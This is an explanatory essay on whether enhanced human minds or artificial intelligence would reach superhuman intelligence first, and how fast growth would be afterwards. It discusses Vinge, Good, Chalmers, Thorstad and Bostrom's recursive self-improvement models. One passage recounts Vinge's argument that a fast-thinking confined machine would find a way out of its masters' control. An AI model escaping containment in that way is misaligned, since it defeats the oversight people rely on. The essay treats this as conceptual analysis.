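# Enhanced Human Minds and Artificial Intelligence as Routes to Superhuman Intelligence, and How Fast Growth Would Be After Each

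## The two routes and what is meant by growth

Superhuman intelligence is intelligence greater than that of the most capable unenhanced human. Writers have mostly considered two ways of reaching it. Intelligence amplification (IA) extends what human minds can do, with tools, implants or biological change. The other route is to build an artificial mind (AI) that reaches superhuman intelligence without a person at the centre. Many of these writers expect runaway growth by either route, because once better minds than ours do research, some of that research will go into making still better minds, and each round should come sooner than the last. The usual argument doesn't depend on what the minds run on. But brains and computers differ greatly in how quickly anyone can improve them, copy them or speed them up, so it is an open question whether the argument holds equally for both.

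"Superintelligence" is a stronger term. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom deliberately did not specify how such an intellect would come about, so a sufficiently enhanced person would qualify.

### Vinge's four ways

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge put the two routes side by side at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In the published version, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

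1. Developers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
3. Interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find means to improve the natural human intellect.

People usually picture only the first item on the list, the AI project. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces IA. It seemed more mundane, but he thought it could also lead to superhuman intelligence. Biology stood somewhat apart in 1993 because, unlike the other routes, it did not depend on better computer hardware. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) counted bioscience as a form of IA too. A later version of the list, which Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity* reproduces, has five scenarios. The new one is "Digital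 Gaia", in which the world's embedded microprocessors together amount to a superhuman being. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he stood by that in 2010.

His claim about speed applies to all of these ways. He argued that when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much more rapid and will probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He supported this with an analogy. Natural selection tests things in the world, in real time, while humans can run "what-ifs" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran the what-ifs faster still would outpace humans by a similar margin. The analogy is decent, but it depends on faster simulation, which is much easier to achieve in a computer than in a brain.

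On which route was easier Vinge did take a side. He thought it very likely that IA was "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI. A human being comes with the hardest development problems already solved, so building up from what we are ought to be easier than working out what we are and then making machines that are all of that. He offered two precedents from biology, which he called conjectural: Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to something more primitive based on crystal growth, and Lynn Margulis's case for mutualism as a driving force in evolution. He also thought IA was well under way, mostly unrecognised by the people developing it. A person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation, he wrote, could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. (Researchers have since measured what the person adds once the machine can sit the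 test alone.)

This argument is about how hard it is to reach superhuman intelligence, not how fast growth would be afterwards. A route that is easier to start because it reuses the brain may also be limited to the brain's pace of change. Vinge also didn't think every kind of IA was easy, and the easy route he described in 1993 consists mostly of tools and networks. He thought a link into the brain carrying 100 bits per second seemed feasible and would already help stroke patients. He expected a high-bandwidth connection that added to the brain's existing paths to be a "vastly more intractable" problem, and his best idea was to install the hardware while an embryo's brain was still forming, starting with animals.

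### Amplifiers before Vinge

The idea of amplifying intelligence was by then nearly forty years old. The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby thought that solving a problem is largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of selecting the right item from a set. Since a machine can amplify selection, Ashby (1956) concluded in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that people could amplify intellectual power much as they amplify muscle power. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider logged his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) therefore proposed a partnership in which people set the goals and frame the hypotheses while computers do the routine work in between. Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart adopted the phrase "intelligence amplification",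 after hesitating because he had no plan to raise anyone's native intelligence. *Augmenting Human Intellect* attributes the amplified intelligence to the whole system of a trained person together with language, artifacts and methods.

The amplifier proposed in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) was hardly a human enhancement. Ashby compared looking for cleverer people to a Roman engineer's hope of breeding stronger slaves. The big gains in physical power came when people stopped relying on muscle, and he expected gains in intellectual power to come in the same way. He argued that a designer need only choose the thing that will do the choosing, which was his answer to the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. For example, someone who chooses between two plumbers makes a one-bit selection, and the secretary who then finds that plumber's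 number among 50,000 in the directory makes a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby's own device, the homeostat, tried random settings from a stock of some 300,000 until it found one that held four needles steady at the centre. Nobody had worked out beforehand which settings would do this.

Ashby's homeostat was very far from a mind. But if he was right in principle, a builder could make a mind better than their own without first working out what a mind is. That would remove much of Vinge's reason for thinking AI is the harder route. The remaining reason is that enhancement starts with brains that already work.

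### Tools, implants and biological change

Kinds of enhancement differ in what they alter, and a tool outside the body leaves the brain unchanged. Erler and Müller give the example of a calculator, which helps people get the right product without making them better at multiplication. They define an enhancement in the full sense as something that either improves a person's functioning beyond the normal or gives the person a capability that unenhanced people lack. They use "intellectual augmentation" for the wider class of things that improve mental performance, including mere tools, and IA in Vinge's sense is about as broad.

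Cybernetic enhancement connects a living brain to a computer through a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Implanted electrodes give sharper readings than an electroencephalography headset, which picks up brain activity from outside the skull, but they carry the risks of surgery. Biological change alters the brain itself, by genetic or other means.

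The rate of growth depends a good deal on which part of the combination keeps improving. A person who works with a computer benefits whenever the computer improves, without having to change, while a person with an altered brain can improve further only as fast as biology allows. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a 2010 talk, Vinge (2010) observed that in any union of people and networks, the human side is limited to a few billion people, however good the networks are, while the machine side has much more room to grow.

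Brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is close enough to reproduce its behaviour, falls between the two routes. An emulated mind would be human in origin, and Vinge listed "mind uploads" beside IA among the human-centred possibilities. But it would also be software, and Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, groups emulations with AI because both allow mental capital to be copied. That grouping seems better for questions about growth.

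### Which singularity

Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence "the Singularity", and other writers have since used the word for so many things that Sandberg could list nine meanings. He found three main groups among them, which match the three schools of thought that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had set out:

- **Accelerating change.** Technology feeds on itself, so it grows along smooth and typically exponential curves, and one can read future dates off them. Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate.
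- **Event horizon.** Once minds smarter than ours exist, we can no longer predict what happens. Yudkowsky credits this one to Vinge.
- **Intelligence explosion.** Smarter minds apply their intelligence to making minds smarter still, an argument that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965.

The three schools support one another in their mild forms, but Yudkowsky pointed out that their strong forms conflict. For example, someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending the historical trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is forecasting what those minds will do, which the event-horizon school thinks is impossible. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after those minds take it over.

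Here, "singularity" means the runaway growth that people expect once superhuman minds create still better minds. This is close to the intelligence explosion and is one of the ideas in Vinge's essay. The definition leaves out unpredictability and does not require anything to become infinite. Vinge explained that he took the word from mathematics, where it can mark a place at which some regularity breaks down, and Sandberg thought that few people, if any, believed in literally infinite progress. The term does not imply a particular speed. Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and has a beginning and end that people might argue about, from a hard takeoff, which might be over in less than 100 hours.

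Forethought's recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* uses the term "intelligence explosion" more narrowly, to cover only machines. The types differ by feedback loop, in which a gain in intelligence speeds up the work that produces the next gain. AI might improve its software, its chip technology, or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and the chip production loop has the longest because it needs new factories.

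### What can grow

"Growth" can refer to at least four things here: the quality of thought, meaning which problems a mind can solve given unlimited time; the speed of thought; the number of minds; and the output of science and the economy. One can increase without another. For example, faster thinking does not shorten an experiment that takes a year to run, and a country can double its number of scientists without any of them becoming cleverer.

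Vinge had names for two of the four. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality that runs fast. He introduced it to explain why nobody could safely keep a superhuman machine locked up. If you were confined to your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, you would have a year of thought for every half minute of theirs, and over some years of your own time you would surely find a way out. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in quality, which Vinge thought more important. To show why, he asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would reach even one human insight after a thousand years of its own time.

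A dog's mind would presumably not reach human insight however fast it ran, but this shows only that speed cannot make up for a missing ability. Humans have the abilities that science and engineering require, and a few centuries of thinking at the ordinary human rate have produced a great deal. A human-level mind that got through those centuries in a few hours might well find out how to build a better mind, and so move from weak to strong superhumanity. The prisoner in Vinge's own example escapes by speed alone. Vinge could say little about strong superhumanity, except that such beings would communicate at widely varying bandwidths, some far above speech or writing, and that pieces of a self could be copied and merged. Both would be easier for software than for a brain.

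Whether any of these quantities runs away depends on how strongly it feeds its own increase. Sandberg discusses a simple model in which knowledge *X* grows at the rate

*dX/dt = g·X^φ*

where *g* sets the basic pace and the exponent *φ* says how much existing knowledge helps to produce more. Take *g* as 0.02 per year and start *X* at 1. The successive doublings then take this many years:

| *φ* | First doubling | Second | Third | Behaviour |
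|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 59 | 83 | Growth continues but keeps slowing in percentage terms |
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 35 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | Each doubling takes half as long; the curve reaches infinity in year 50 |

Economists have tended to rule out values of *φ* above 1 because the infinity they imply is absurd. Sandberg thinks this is too hasty, because such a model can describe growth well for a long time and fail only near that infinity, when something it leaves out becomes dominant.

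An increase in the number of minds can by itself produce the growth in the bottom row of the table. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg reviews, more people have more ideas, and better technology supports more people. The population ends up growing at a rate proportional to its own square, which is the case *φ* = 2, even though individuals become no cleverer or quicker. Raising and training another human researcher takes decades. If minds become copyable, that wait disappears, and Sandberg expects extremely rapid growth.

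### Arriving, growing and ending up

People often conflate three questions: which route reaches superhuman intelligence first, which grows faster afterwards, and whether both end in the same kind of mind. The easier-road argument concerns only the first. Licklider distinguished the first two as early as 1960. He conceded the distant future to "machines alone", but expected that people and computers working together would first make the main intellectual advances for a time. A study group for the US Air Force had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left about fifteen years to use the partnership, though Licklider allowed that it might be 10 or 500.

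Reaching superhuman intelligence first may matter little if growth afterwards is slow. If enhanced people appear twenty years before superhuman machines, and each further generation takes twenty-five years to raise and educate, the machines will arrive before the second generation starts work. Vinge seems to have moved toward this view. *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Stewart Brand's summary of a later Vinge talk, reports that he expected AIs to drive the transition, and the notes from 2010 include the remark that in this context "biological life doesn't have legs".

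Vinge worried in 1993 that enhanced humans would retain the rivalry that had evolved over millions of years, and thought that a creature built from scratch might be more benign. By 2010 he was comparing the coming period to the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared in a geologically short time, and he wondered whether the first kinds of superhuman mind would block the rest. The two routes could also converge. Vinge relayed the writer David Brin's suggestion that computers might serve as an extra layer of cortex, with as much processing power as anyone cares to add, while the organic brain continues to supply the desires and goals. A person who kept adding to that layer would eventually do nearly all of their thinking in the machine.

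## Good's intelligence explosion argument, applied to machines and to people

The case for runaway growth goes back to a few lines in I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument runs as follows:

1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
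2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines still.
4. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good added that people would not need to invent anything after the first such machine, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge quoted the passage in 1993, along with Good's forecast that someone would more likely than not build the machine in the twentieth century. Good thought that designing it would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, whereas Ashby thought a builder could do without a theory of the mind. Good's paper also proposes a theory of how groups of neurons work together.

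Much of the argument rests on the definition. If the machine is better than us at everything, it is better at designing machines, so it can design a better machine than any we can design. If we designed it, it can therefore design a machine better than itself. *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, spells out this step, which Good left implicit. The step relies on humans having designed the first machine. This condition matters when the argument is applied to people, because nobody designed the geniuses we have had so far.

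An explosion also needs the process to repeat. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good assumed this repetition, in which the first machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and so on. Good's passage doesn't specify how large each gain would be or how long it would take. Ord calls any such process "recursive self-improvement", even if the gains quickly fizzle out.

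### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers wanted a version in which anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise they rejected. He defined three levels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, so it corresponds to superhuman intelligence as defined here. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

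- **Equivalence:** there will be AI before long.
- **Extension:** if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- **Amplification:** if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, shortages of resources, lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

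Chalmers defended the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He also argued that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Enhancement doesn't need this premise because human-level minds already exist, which is the head start Vinge described.

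The amplification premise restates Good's argument. The first AI+ system, AI₁, exceeds its creator, AI₀, in intelligence by some amount δ. If AI₁ can create an AI₂ that exceeds it by at least δ, and each later system can do the same, the series eventually reaches AI++. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

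The size of the total gain depends heavily on whether that thesis is true. Suppose each system is 10% more intelligent than its creator, on some measure where percentages make sense. Then 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. If the gains instead halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are. Both series begin with the same step, so we could not tell from a single successful round of improvement which one we were in.

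Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system that people can make, and only for as many rounds as it takes to reach superintelligence. The argument also requires some capacity that helps its possessor create systems with more of the same capacity, and a link between that capacity and other abilities that matter. It can work even if there is no single quantity called intelligence. Programming ability is an obvious candidate for this capacity in machines, and the candidate in people would be skill at enhancing people, which is much narrower than being clever.

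### Extendible methods

Chalmers supports the extension premise with the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Programming looks extendible, since developers can improve almost any program. If machine learning produced the first human-level AI, developers could improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Simulated evolution looks extendible in a similar way.

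Reproduction is the standard way of making a human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because parents have no way to adjust it to produce greater intelligence. Chalmers notes that if we have better sex, it doesn't follow that our babies will be geniuses. Reproducing more often or more carefully produces more human minds in roughly the same range as before. Genetic engineering might change that, but then the extendible method would be the engineering.

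Brain emulation has a similar problem, because past a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same brain. Chalmers thought emulations could still speed up the search for an extendible method, because people could run them faster, run many together, modify them or study them.

Enhancing human minds, the supposedly easier route, starts with a working mind but no extendible method for making better ones. The artificial route had no human-level mind in 2010, but it starts with a method that developers can extend. Vinge compared the two starting points. The argument for an explosion depends more on the method, because the method has to keep improving.

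Chalmers included enhanced brains in the argument. He listed genetic, pharmacological, surgical and educational methods, as well as implants and better surroundings, and he thought an enhanced person might find further enhancements that we cannot. He classed people with non-biological parts in their cognitive systems as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent person with an implant would be an AI+. But he expected that as long as a biological core remained, its processing speed, and perhaps its architecture, would limit enhancement. He suspected that such enhancement would be "at best a first stage" of an explosion.

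### "Person" in place of "machine"

A comment on *SRG 4*, a post for a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, rewrote Good's passage to apply to people. The commenter defined an ultraintelligent person as one who far surpasses everyone else at all intellectual activities. In this version, improving people is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people, and there would be an intelligence explosion. The commenter also kept Good's proviso, that the person must be docile enough to tell the rest of us how to control them. The commenter asked whether the argument works, and someone replied that it looked good, with the same caveats as the original.

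Good's argument doesn't establish that an ultraintelligent person would excel at improving people. If people can hardly do this at all, someone could be better at it than everyone else and still do it badly. Another participant in the discussion imagined an ultraintelligent wasp that was far superior to other wasps in every intellectual respect but still couldn't build a simple computing machine, let alone a greater intelligence.

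Good's argument also doesn't apply to a person who is simply born brilliant. The mathematician John von Neumann was cleverer than nearly everyone around him, but no one had made him that way, so his ability doesn't imply that he could have produced someone cleverer than himself. Good's machine is different because people built it, which proves that building it was possible and gives the machine a design to improve on. The argument applies to people only once somebody has a method of enhancement that produces people more able than anyone before them.

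Improving people is also only partly an intellectual activity. Someone with a perfect theory of how genes shape the brain would still want to see how the children developed. Machine design requires chips, electricity and experiments too, but a software designer can test many changes without waiting for children to grow up.

Another objection in the reading group was that even somebody well above von Neumann's level would lack the time and memory to be an expert in every field at once, so nobody may ever meet the definition of an ultraintelligent person. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it barely weakens the argument. A team could divide up the fields, and an explosion only requires the team's joint skill at enhancement to grow.

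*The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012) describes a similar argument, which a teacher in the audience came up with at one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley. Define a superteacher as someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubted that any simple extension of teacher training would produce a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better. He also suspected that the brain's capacity would bring diminishing returns.

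This parody is the best available evidence about the argument for people, because teachers really have been training teachers for thousands of years. This has enormously increased what people know, while their brains have stayed much the same.

IQ scores also rose by about three points per decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that this trend and cultural development would eventually lead to superintelligence by themselves. Chalmers replied that three centuries of the Flynn effect would add 90 points, which might reach AI+ but not AI++. Even that assumes the trend continues, and the reading group noted in its post that it may be ending. The rise can also be explained without a feedback loop. The group discussed two causes, better nutrition and less lead in children's blood, each of which can happen only once.

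### A thousand exceptional scientists

Bostrom thought that genetic technologies might one day give a whole population an average intelligence above that of anyone in history. If a thousand people, each more able than any scientist who has ever lived, started work at thirty with generous funding and the single task of making people more intelligent, what could they change in themselves, and what could they change only in their successors?

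People with enhanced minds could quickly improve their tools, their training and how they divide the work. They might also find helpful drugs, and perhaps useful implants. The inventors would benefit from these improvements, so each one could speed up the search for the next. But several of these improvements have limits. A drug that corrects a shortage of a brain chemical can correct it only once, and a team can only become so well organised. Computers are the tools with the most room for improvement, and relying on them more and more would gradually turn the project into work on AI.

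None of the thousand could benefit from a method that acts while the brain is forming. If they learned to alter an embryo's genes so that it grew a better brain, only their successors would benefit. The same limit applies to Vinge's idea of installing hardware in an embryo.

This alone doesn't defeat Good's argument, because his machine doesn't improve itself either. It designs other machines, and in Chalmers's version each AI creates the next. An explosion can happen even if no one benefits from their own discoveries, as long as their successors can do the same work better.

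But a new AI system can start with a copy of what its predecessor learned, while a child has to learn even how to talk. The thousand scientists' children would have to study what their parents knew, including anything discovered in the meantime, before they could add to it. A child is also limited to the embryonic changes available at conception. If the scientists find one method in year five and a better one in year ten, the children conceived with the first method won't benefit from the second.

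Suppose that the first enhanced children are born in year six of the project and start research at twenty-five. For the first thirty years, no one it has enhanced from birth works on it. The project may be an excellent research institute and make many discoveries, but the feedback loop through better brains hasn't yet completed a cycle. How much this matters depends on the generation time, the time from starting to design an improved mind to having that mind do research.

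The scientists also seem to have little reason to work only on brains. By assumption they are better than anyone else at designing machines, which is the activity in Good's original argument. If they judged that an artificial mind was within reach and easier to improve than their children, the argument about people would become the argument about machines after a single generation. Chalmers expected a similar shift. He thought that at some point either enhancement would do away with the biological core or designers would build wholly new systems.

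Neither route has to continue without limit. Chalmers's argument requires only enough rounds to reach superintelligence, but 49 rounds of 10% would still be hard to achieve in a brain. The scientists would have to keep finding improvements that are compatible with all the earlier ones, in an organ that has to grow from a single cell and fit inside a living body. A machine designer who reaches a dead end can switch to a different architecture.

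### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He objects only to the claims about growth. According to the hypothesis, machines will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that such growth will happen.

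He starts with the burden of proof, arguing that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and that fast growth often stops. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the growth of world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations instead projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a good warning for both routes, but the population record also shows that growth can accelerate for a very long time before it stops. Growth rates rose over something like a million years, a pattern that Kremer's model explains.

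The next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Chip companies kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, from 1971 to 2014 by adding people and money, while research productivity in the industry fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that the difficulty is in the problems themselves, so cleverer researchers would face it too.

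That objection applies to both routes but seems worse for people. Whether growth slows depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly the research effort expands. Ord explains that in recent economic models, more efficient AI amounts to a larger research workforce on the same computers, which can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A better method of enhancing embryos adds no researchers to the existing workforce. Thorstad himself grants that machines have one advantage here, because unlike people they don't struggle to master an ever larger stock of knowledge.

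Bottlenecks are the third reason. If developers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad's examples are components of an algorithm and the building of mines, power plants and chip factories. The obvious bottleneck on the human route is childhood. If a round of improvement takes thirty years, and growing up and education take twenty-five of them, even instantaneous research would make the round only 1.2 times faster.

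Physical limits also apply to both machines and enhanced brains. The best chips already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and they are difficult to power without overheating. Chalmers replies to this sort of argument that human brains are unlikely to be near the limits of what physics allows. That leaves machines plenty of room above the human level. Enhancement has less room, since a brain made of living cells would reach its own limits much sooner.

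Thorstad's last reason applies only to machines. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), however, report in *From AGI to ASI* that performance on many machine-learning tests has accelerated, which suggests that capabilities have recently grown faster than linearly over time. They also estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better hardware, grows about tenfold each year, so the recent gains still come from exponential growth in inputs.

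### How well the criticism stands up

Thorstad has a strong case against Chalmers's defence of the proportionality thesis. Chalmers suggested that relatively small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design. His example was that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it shows at most that the thesis held in that field at that time. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing computers, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability.

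People can just as easily be very intelligent without being good at improving intelligence. Our thousand scientists might be brilliant physicists with no gift for neurobiology. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the same worry among the standard objections, that a very intelligent system might not be especially good at self-improvement. Chalmers could argue only about design ability instead of intelligence, as the more general version of his argument allows. Thorstad replies that Turing's machines had no obvious design ability to pass on. That was a fair point about Turing's machines, but AI systems now help write the code for new AI systems.

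Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom is about recalcitrance, Bostrom's word for how hard it is to make a system more intelligent per unit of effort. Bostrom's most explosive model requires recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises. Bostrom assumed this because he thought computers had been doubling in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad is right that the effort had risen enormously, which means that hardware was becoming harder to improve. This removes the support for that model, but slower growth could still take machines well past human intelligence.

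In their direct reply, *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) treat the singularity hypothesis as a claim about a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. They distinguish a weak version from a strong one and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. They also offer empirical evidence that strong growth is plausible in machine learning.

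Their critics questioned whether more computing power amounts to more researchers. A reader objected that two copies of one AI system are not like two people with different training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini answered with an imaginary researcher called Ava, one of the best at a top laboratory. If the laboratory keeps hiring people, each is likely to be less talented than the last, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the original and can retrain. The reader thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots. Both points seem right, and the strengths and weaknesses are reversed for enhanced people. A thousand of them would bring a thousand different backgrounds to the problem, but adding one more would take decades.

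As of the end of 2026, researchers haven't settled whether growth would be sustained. Genewein and colleagues, citing Thorstad, call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They expect growth in any finite system to follow an S-shaped curve, though no one knows at what level it will flatten. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, likewise cautions that gains over a few generations don't imply sustained acceleration, and that a larger gain in one generation needn't make the next one arrive sooner. The two series that both begin with a 10% gain present the same difficulty.

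### Objections to only one route

Several of Chalmers's commentators doubted that machines could become intelligent in the relevant sense. Three thought that AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that designers could give an AI a body and a society if it needed them. Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer cannot create a system of a more powerful computational class, so AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers pointed out that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, in which case a system could be much more intelligent than Einstein without belonging to a more powerful one. Even if these objections succeeded, they would not apply to enhancement, since enhanced people already have understanding, bodies and a culture.

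*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) contains a more technical objection to the machine version. It assumes that a machine which designs another knows the second machine's code and knows that the second machine's mathematical beliefs are true. Under those assumptions, the designer always ranks above its creation on a scale of infinite numbers called ordinals. Every descending series of ordinals ends, so the chain of machines must end too. This limit can be avoided if designers collaborate. The assumption of complete knowledge also fits machine learning poorly, since developers write the training procedure and then have to find out what the trained system can do, and it fits parents even worse.

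Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, since people, or the systems they create, may decide not to go on. This obstacle would affect the two routes differently. An intelligence explosion in machines might need only one system that greatly valued creating more intelligent successors, provided it was the first able to do so. The human route would need a great many parents to want enhanced children. Those children, once grown, would have to want the same for theirs, and to choose research on enhancement over everything else that exceptionally able people can do.

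## How the length of a generation sets the rate of growth

If people on both routes want to keep improving minds, how fast intelligence grows depends on how much each round of improvement adds and how long it takes. Most published models concentrate on the size of the improvements and whether they get harder to find. That works fairly well for software, because a new version can start work soon after someone thinks of it, but less well for people, because with some improvements to the brain it would take decades before the enhanced people were working as researchers.

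### Bostrom's equation

The best-known model comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort put into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Katja Grace, who ran the online reading group on the book, pointed out in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) that the equation is true by definition. It can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies how optimization power and recalcitrance change as intelligence rises.

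In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) wrote the equation as *dI/dt = O/R* and worked out what happens when effort rises with intelligence and recalcitrance either stays constant or rises too. The table adds other cases. In all of them, intelligence *I* starts at 1 and at first increases by 0.1 a year.

| Effort *O* | Recalcitrance *R* | *I* after 5 years | *I* after 9 years | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
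| Constant | Constant | 1.5 | 1.9 | Linear |
| Proportional to *I* | Constant | 1.65 | 2.46 | Exponential |
| Proportional to *I* | Proportional to *I* | 1.5 | 1.9 | Linear |
| Proportional to *I* | Proportional to *I*² | 1.41 | 1.67 | Slower than linear |
| Proportional to *I* | Proportional to 1/*I* | 2 | 10 | Faster than exponential; infinite in year 10 |

In the top row, a team of fixed size improves a system that gives it no help. In the other rows, the system improves itself, so every gain adds to the effort. Bostrom expected effort to rise after machines reached the human level, because they would attract money and researchers. He expected them to reach a "crossover" later, after which most of their further improvement would come from their own work.

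Crossover alone doesn't produce an explosion. If each gain makes the next one proportionately harder, a system that improves itself gets no further than one improved by a fixed team. Benthall thought this plausible, because a system would probably find the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for the rest. Humanity has been past its own crossover from the start, since people have always done all the work of improving people, yet that work has hardly changed human brains.

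### Recalcitrance by method

Bostrom considered the recalcitrance of each method separately. Grace's summary gives the following ratings:

| Method | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|
| Public health and diet | Rises steeply |
| Drugs | Rises, though some easy gains may remain because the field has had little attention |
| Genetic enhancement | Falls as methods improve, then rises; the time children take to mature limits growth |
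| Organisations | High; a vast effort makes the world only a couple of per cent more productive each year |
| The internet | Perhaps moderate, but likely to rise |
| Brain emulation | Hard to judge beforehand; probably falls after the first human emulation, and eventually rises |
| AI algorithms | Hard to judge; could be very low if only one key insight is missing |
| Knowledge for an AI to absorb | Possibly very low, because a machine could quickly read what people have written |
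| Computer hardware | Potentially low, because a project can simply buy more |

Maturation appears only under genetic enhancement, and it doesn't fit the equation well. In the equation, doubling the optimization power makes intelligence rise twice as fast, but a government that doubles its budget for enhancing embryos does not make the children grow up in half the time. Extra effort can overcome difficulty, at least up to a point, but it does little to shorten a delay. The maturation delay Bostrom mentions is therefore a different kind of limit from the other entries, and probably a more important one for the human route.

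Some of the low ratings for machines are for gains that a project can make only once. A commenter on Grace's post asked why anyone would have a human-level machine that could read very fast but hadn't already read most of the internet, and made the same point about cheap hardware. This objection has held up well, since developers trained language models on much of the public web long before they could do research.

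Grace broke Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff into ten steps. She thought the most controversial was the assumption that a high ratio of effort to recalcitrance would produce explosive growth, unless crossover was already close. She argued that if Google made its search engine 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, so the feedback would take a long while to have much effect. Hanson had raised a similar doubt about Engelbart's plan for computer tools that would help their makers build better tools. Grace also found that when government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, measures of progress showed surprisingly little response. One technology isn't much evidence, but Bostrom had offered little to show how strongly attention and money speed up research.

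Benthall's other argument concerns prediction, which any intelligent system must be good at. A system can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or collecting better data. Accuracy can't go beyond perfect calculation, speed is limited by the hardware, and a system has no intelligent way to choose its starting assumptions before it has seen any data. Only better data has no obvious limit, and the system has to interact with the world to get it. Benthall concluded that a system could not improve its predictions very far by rewriting itself.

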